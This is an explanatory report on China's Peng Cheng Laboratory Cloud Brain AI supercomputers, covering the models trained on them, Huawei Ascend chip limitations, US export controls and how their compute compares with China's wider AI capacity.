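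Another Shenzhen machine, LineShine, led both editions. People could easily mistake it for Cloud Brain III, but the two have different owners, designers and chips. LineShine is at the National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen, which built it with the Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center and other partners, according to Dongarra's *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (2026). Lu Yutong, a professor at Sun Yat-sen University, led the design team, as Shenzhen Government Online's *Guangdong-developed LineShine tops latest TOP500 supercomputer ranking* (2026) reports. The machine uses Chinese general-purpose processors with 304 cores each and no accelerators, and it reached 2,198 petaFLOPS on Linpack.

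On a related test that allows lower precision, LineShine came fourth with 7,920 petaFLOPS, less than half the speed of the American leader, El Capitan. This measured result is not directly comparable with Cloud Brain III's 10,000 petaFLOPS, which is the theoretical peak of the part of that machine in trial operation. Tom's Hardware describes LineShine as a champion at 64-bit arithmetic but not a leading machine for AI training.

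Absence from the TOP500 is weak evidence. China stopped submitting its fastest machines after years of American restrictions on its computing industry. Tom's Hardware dates the change to around 2021, and The Express Tribune (2026) dates it to around 2023. LineShine was the only big system China reported for the November 2026 list (TOP500, 2026). American technology companies mostly don't submit their machines either. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California's Institute for Global Conflict and Cooperation told The Express Tribune that LineShine would not make the top five if the big cloud companies entered their machines.

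### The models trained on Cloud Brain II

A large model is better evidence than a ranking in one respect, because training one requires the chips, network, storage and software to work together for days or weeks. The best-documented case is PanGu-α, a language model that the laboratory and Huawei published in April 2021. Its largest version was slightly bigger than GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. The team trained it with MindSpore on 2,048 Ascend 910s, half of Cloud Brain II, and filtered 80 terabytes of raw text down to 1.1 terabytes of Chinese text. The team also trained versions with 2.6 billion and 13 billion parameters.

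Within months of opening, Cloud Brain II could run a single job on more than 2,000 Chinese accelerators, a considerable achievement at the time for a chip with little software. How well the chips ran is less clear. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, a word or piece of a word. At an assumed 30% of their peak speed, the chips could have trained the 200-billion-parameter version on 300 billion tokens, the amount OpenAI used for GPT-3, in about 26 days. That was a practical length for a training run in 2021.

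In December 2021 the Chinese internet company Baidu published ERNIE 3.0 Titan, a 260-billion-parameter model developed with the laboratory. Baidu trained it partly on Cloud Brain II using its own software framework, PaddlePaddle, so the machine was not limited to MindSpore. But the training also used Nvidia V100s in Baidu's cluster, which makes Titan weaker evidence than PanGu-α that China could train large models without American chips.

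A separate Baidu paper on PaddlePaddle reports 91.7% "weak scalability" for a 260-billion-parameter ERNIE model on thousands of processors. When the engineers added processors and increased the work in proportion, each processor kept 91.7% of its original speed. This is a good result for the network and the software, but it doesn't measure how close each processor was to its peak speed, so a slow program can also score well.

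The laboratory followed these with its own family, Peng Cheng Mind (鹏城·脑海), whose main model, from 2023, again had 200 billion parameters. In December 2025, the laboratory and Tsinghua released Kaiyuan-2B, a two-billion-parameter model, along with its training data and methods so that other researchers could reproduce it. Kaiyuan-2B is useful for studying how to train models cheaply, but it was never meant to compete with DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model from a year earlier. The leading Chinese open models came from companies, including V3, which DeepSeek trained on Nvidia chips.

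### Difficulties with Ascend

Kaiyuan-2B also shows a weakness of the older hardware. Most developers now train in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that can represent extremely large and small values. The original Ascend 910 supports only the older FP16 format, which has a much narrower range. A value too large for FP16 becomes infinite and can ruin the training run. The Kaiyuan-2B team changed the model's design to keep training stable in FP16, probably because of the chips available to it. Developers with newer chips do not need to make such changes, and Huawei added bfloat16 to the 910B, the next version of the chip.

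Software is the other recurring problem. Most AI researchers write their programs in PyTorch, a framework that was developed mainly around Nvidia's chips. To run a program on Ascend, they have to convert it to MindSpore or use an adapter, then check that the model still gives the same results. An operation that runs well on an Nvidia chip may be slow on Ascend or missing, in which case somebody has to write it.

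Training models on newer Ascend chips is still difficult. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had failed to complete a successful training run for its next model on Ascend chips, even with Huawei engineers on site to help. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Ascend for inference, the much easier job of running a finished model.

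## How much do the machines add to China's domestic AI compute under US export controls?

When complete, Cloud Brain III will equal about 2% of the AI computing power China had in mid-2025, and a smaller share of what China has now. The project's defenders therefore emphasize its influence more than its size, arguing that other institutions learned from Cloud Brain II how to build large clusters from Huawei chips. That skill is valuable because US export controls have made Nvidia's chips hard to buy and Huawei's hard to manufacture.

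### The controls on Huawei and on chips

In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, so suppliers needed a licence to sell it American technology. Huawei could still pay a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies, to produce its designs, and it used TSMC in Taiwan for the Ascend 910. A May 2020 rule extended the licence requirement to chips that foreign foundries made to Huawei's designs with American tools, so TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei in mid-September 2020. Cloud Brain II began trial operation about a month later, so TSMC had almost certainly delivered the machine's 4,096 chips before shipments stopped.

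The rules of October 2022 applied to all of China instead of one company. They required licences for the machines that make advanced chips, and for chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed of links between chips. Nvidia responded by selling Chinese customers versions of its chips with slower links. In October 2023 the department dropped the link-speed test, which brought those versions under the controls. It also covered more kinds of chipmaking equipment and extended the equipment rules to 21 more countries under US arms embargoes, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of fast memory that sit beside an accelerator's processor.

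### The listing of the laboratory

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put Peng Cheng Laboratory on the Entity List on 6 January 2025. Under BIS's *Revisions to the Entity List* (2025), suppliers need a licence to send the lab any item subject to US export rules, and officials will normally refuse applications.

BIS gave one set of reasons for seven Chinese organisations, including optics institutes in Changchun and Shanghai. It accused them of acquiring or trying to acquire American goods to support China's military modernisation. It also cited ties to hypersonic weapons, software that models weapons and the damage they do, and "military-civil fusion", the policy of putting civilian research to military use. BIS did not specify in the notice which of these activities involved the laboratory, and did not mention Cloud Brain or the cyber range.

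Fang Binxing, who is behind the cyber range, has called for China to use AI to make cyberattacks more adaptable, secret and effective. MERICS thinks this makes a purely defensive purpose less likely. It also points to the laboratory's research on networks for aerospace and unmanned vehicles, and on generated media that could serve information operations. This research could have military uses, but it isn't evidence of a particular military project. Outsiders have little chance of checking for one, because a training cluster can run almost any AI job.

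China's Ministry of Commerce objected the next day, accusing Washington of stretching the idea of national security and abusing export controls, according to Xinhua's *China opposes addition of 11 firms in U.S. 'entity list'* (2025). The ministry responded for all 11 Chinese organisations in the notice and did not address the accusations one by one. The laboratory does not seem to have replied publicly.

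The listing probably had little effect on Cloud Brain III, since Gao had announced the choice of Huawei's chip 14 months earlier. It has more effect on purchases of the American software, instruments and ordinary processors that a large research institute uses.

### Rented chips

US policy loosened slightly in January 2026, when BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, these include Nvidia's H200, an H100 with more memory, provided that a third party tests the chips in the United States and American customers have enough supply. The change had no obvious benefit for the laboratory, because its own listing still carries a presumption of denial.

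Since November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to Chinese-owned firms, even outside China, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. But Chinese companies could still rent time on chips that foreign companies owned. The complete Cloud Brain III is equivalent to about 16,000 H100s. ServerNews (2026), a Russian trade site citing the *South China Morning Post*, puts the capacity that Chinese companies rent this way at the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026, and reports a forecast of 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

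On 19 November 2026 the United States also restricted renting remote access to chips. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop Chinese customers from getting round the limits on physical shipments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Data centres that already provide it have 90 days to obtain a licence.

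The rule's threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. At 16 bits, that is 750 petaFLOPS, or about 760 H100s. A foreign data centre, or a group of linked ones, can therefore supply only three quarters of Cloud Brain II's compute before the rule applies. If the rule cut off 2% of China's rented capacity, the loss would exceed all the compute Cloud Brain III will provide.

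### How much of China's total?

The table uses 16-bit peak speeds, because the sources differ in precision and some only count chips.

| | PetaFLOPS at 16 bits | Compared with the complete Cloud Brain III |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud Brain II | About 1,000 | 0.06 |
| China Mobile's Harbin cluster | 6,930 | 0.4 |
| Cloud Brain III, part in trial operation | 10,000 | 0.6 |
| Cloud Brain III, complete | 16,000 | 1 |
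| Huawei's Horinger site, August 2026 | About 80,000 | 5 |
| Huawei's 384-chip supernodes, September 2025 | About 90,000 | 5.6 |
| All of China, June 2025 | 788,000 | 49 |

The national total comes from *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), a report by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry. It is the best recent figure with a stated precision, but it is well over a year old and the total has grown since. CAICT also gives the speed of the Harbin cluster, but not the precision, so the figure in that row is assumed to be 16-bit.

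Horinger is a Huawei data-centre campus in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.6 × 10^20 operations a second at 8 bits. Halving this for 16 bits gives 80,000 petaFLOPS. Epoch, a research group that tracks AI, bases the estimate on satellite photographs of the cooling equipment, company disclosures and chip efficiency, so it could be off by a good deal, but the gap with Cloud Brain III is too wide for such an error to change the comparison. Horinger's first building, with 19,000 H100-equivalents, was running by June 2025, and another that opened in August 2026 added about 40,000.

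Horinger is itself small by American standards. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) put it at about 7% of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. On those figures, the complete Cloud Brain III would be between 1% and 2% of Colossus 2.

The supernode row comes from a speech by Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (2025), he said the company had deployed more than 300 of its 384-chip supernodes for over 20 customers.

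Sugon 8000, a cluster in Zhengzhou that went into service in July 2026, is harder to compare with Cloud Brain III because press accounts don't include its 16-bit speed. It has 100,000 accelerator cards, about five times as many as Cloud Brain III will have. 今日热点网's *曙光8000正式落成，国产AI基础设施正式迈入十万卡时代* (2026) reports that it runs on chips from Hygon and other Chinese makers. The cluster would match Cloud Brain III if each card ran at just 0.16 petaFLOPS, slightly faster than Nvidia's V100 from 2017, so it is very probably the faster machine for AI. It also does 64-bit arithmetic, which Ascend chips are not built for.

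According to 财联社, Cloud Brain III will be China's largest single "major science facility" for research on trillion-parameter models. That category covers state research installations and excludes the commercial sites that hold most of the chips.

### A public service, a template and a hub

The argument from influence begins with access to Cloud Brain II. 南方日报 counts nearly one thousand models. If they shared the hours open to outsiders equally over almost six years, each had about two days of that time. At 30% efficiency, two days would supply roughly a tenth of the computation used to train GPT-3, so most of the models were probably small or adapted from existing ones. Such jobs are useful to universities and small companies that can't afford a cluster, but they did not produce China's leading models.

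熊 claims in Shenzhen's party newspaper that Cloud Brain II served as a template for 25 AI computing centres, including those in Beijing and Wuhan. 熊 also credits the project with prompting companies such as iFlytek and China Mobile to build more than ten clusters of 10,000 Ascend chips, and with helping to bring shipments of the chips above a million.

The timing fits, at least for the early centres. The one in Wuhan opened in May 2021, seven months after Cloud Brain II began trial operation. But Huawei was already selling the Atlas 900 as a standard product and had its own reasons to find buyers, so some of these centres would surely have been built anyway. Ten clusters of 10,000 chips also make up only about a tenth of the million chips. Not everyone has copied the design, either. Sugon 8000 uses different chips, a different network and a cooling system that immerses the hardware in boiling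 fluorinated liquid. China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) reports that almost every major Chinese vendor at a Shanghai conference in July exhibited a supernode.

The claim that the laboratory's machines serve as a template is much weaker for Cloud Brain III. Huawei had deployed over 300 supernodes a year before the machine opened, so by then the laboratory was following Huawei's other customers. Those customers may still learn something from Cloud Brain III about running 50 supernodes as one system.

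The third claim concerns the China Computing Network, which Cloud Brain III is also due to join. 南方日报 reports that Cloud Brain II is the hub of more than 40 clusters in over 20 cities. In such networks, a user generally submits a program, its data and a request for a certain number of chips. A scheduler finds a centre with suitable chips free, copies the files there, starts the job and sends back the result. CAICT says this is useful because, when demand jumps in one region, the scheduler can use idle machines in another. However, the clusters in the laboratory's network contain different kinds of chip, so a program written for Ascend will not run on all of them without changes.

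Splitting one training run between cities is much harder. Light takes about 1.5 milliseconds to travel through 300 kilometres of fibre, some 750 times the delay inside Cloud Brain II. CAICT reports that the state operator China Unicom has trained a model across that distance at more than 95% of the efficiency of a single cluster, though the link between the sites carried less than a sixteenth of the traffic possible within them. China Mobile did slightly better with a 70-billion-parameter model. These were demonstrations, and everyday jobs on the network are more likely to fit in one centre.

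The laboratory also has a larger rival in the National Supercomputing Internet, which the central government launched in 2024 and which includes Sugon 8000. It connects more than 30 centres with 250,000 accelerators, according to 赵 (2026), in *需求爆炸"！2026世界人工智能大会传出重要信号*.

### Who makes the chips?

An accelerator consists of one or more dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, packaged with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Huawei designs the Ascend dies, but foreign factories have made many of them and most of the memory.

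After TSMC's deliveries ended, Huawei turned to SMIC, China's largest foundry, to make the 910B. The 910C combines two 910B dies in one package. Some of these dies still came from TSMC. The Canadian firm TechInsights found one when it took a 910B apart in 2024, and TSMC then stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese company that had ordered a matching design. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei had obtained about 2.9 million TSMC dies this way. In October 2025, Bloomberg reported that TechInsights had also found TSMC dies in the 910C, along with memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. SemiAnalysis thinks Huawei had stockpiled 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory before the December 2024 controls, enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs.

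If Cloud Brain III uses about 20,500 910Cs, it needs 41,000 dies and 164,000 memory stacks, less than 2% of each stockpile. Huawei could therefore have built the whole machine from foreign parts already in China. No public evidence shows whether it did, so it is safest to read reports of a fully domestic machine as describing its design and assembly.

Domestic chip output is the main limit on expansion. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026. SemiAnalysis was more doubtful because it expected the Chinese memory maker CXMT to produce enough HBM for only 250,000 to 300,000. Both figures were forecasts, and Huawei does not publish its output. Xu announced that the next-generation Ascend 950 would use memory designed by Huawei, but he did not name a manufacturer.

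Xu also conceded that mainland China would lag in chipmaking technology for a relatively long time. He presents supernodes as the answer, since many weaker chips joined by very fast links can do the work of fewer strong ones. This approach uses more electricity. At Horinger's ratio of power to computing speed, the complete Cloud Brain III would draw about 34 megawatts. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia, because it makes fewer chips and they are slower.

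Sovereign compute is capacity that a country can build, run and expand without another country's permission. China can run Cloud Brain III without such permission, but could not be sure of doing the same with Nvidia hardware that needed replacement parts. It is doubtful whether China built the machine without foreign permission. Its ability to expand capacity depends on SMIC, which still relies on foreign chipmaking equipment, and on a domestic memory industry that has only begun to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

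### Empty centres and full ones

Some of China's existing capacity is little used. CAICT found in November 2025 that use varied widely between AI computing centres and that those led by local governments and state investors delivered too little. It blamed a tendency to put construction ahead of operation, but gave no overall idle rate. This complicates the template claim, because the centres that followed Cloud Brain II include public ones of this type, and any that sit unused add to the national total without adding to what China can do.

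Some centres do appear to be heavily used. CAICT reports usage above 80% at a centre in Ningbo, though it chose the case as a model for others. 人民日报's *首个全国产10万卡人工智能超集群正式投用 "超级大脑"运转起来* (2026) reports that Sugon 8000 was fully loaded in its first week and averaged more than 150,000 jobs a day. New users of its network get 200 free card-hours, which must have increased use, and the job count does not show how much of the chips' capacity was used. A senior executive at the chipmaker Moore Threads told China Daily that computing power was in short supply, but the company sells chips and has a commercial interest in saying so.

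Large training clusters can be scarce even while smaller computing centres sit idle. According to CAICT, training a large foundation model takes a cluster of about 10,000 chips, while a centre of a few hundred petaFLOPS can only adapt or run smaller models. Idle time at a smaller centre therefore doesn't help a developer who needs a large cluster. Cloud Brain III is one of the scarcer large clusters, so it is more likely to stay busy. But the laboratory has published no usage rate, and the 70% figure for Cloud Brain II is only the share of hours open to outsiders, whether or not they use them.

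### Why leading developers still want Nvidia

Chinese companies supplied 30% of the AI accelerators sold in China in 2024, double their share a year earlier, according to figures CAICT quotes from the market researcher IDC. By July 2026 their share had passed half, but Nvidia still dominated the training of the most advanced models, as Levi Li (2026) reports in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*. The million H100s' worth of computing capacity that companies rent abroad also suggests that domestic clusters do not serve them equally well.

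Defenders of Cloud Brain can answer that a country needs an alternative before it loses its first choice, and the rule on rented chips strengthens that argument. They can also point to other developers that have trained large models on domestic hardware. CAICT reports that China Mobile, one of the partners in the prize-winning project, trained Jiutian, a model about the size of PanGu-α, on 15 trillion tokens using domestic clusters of about 10,000 chips. That is 50 times as many tokens as OpenAI used for GPT-3. China Telecom has trained a trillion-parameter model on a domestic cluster in Shanghai. Both companies are state-owned and have political reasons to buy Chinese chips, so their choice is weak evidence of which chips are better. But their training runs show that training at this scale on domestic hardware is now possible outside Peng Cheng Laboratory.
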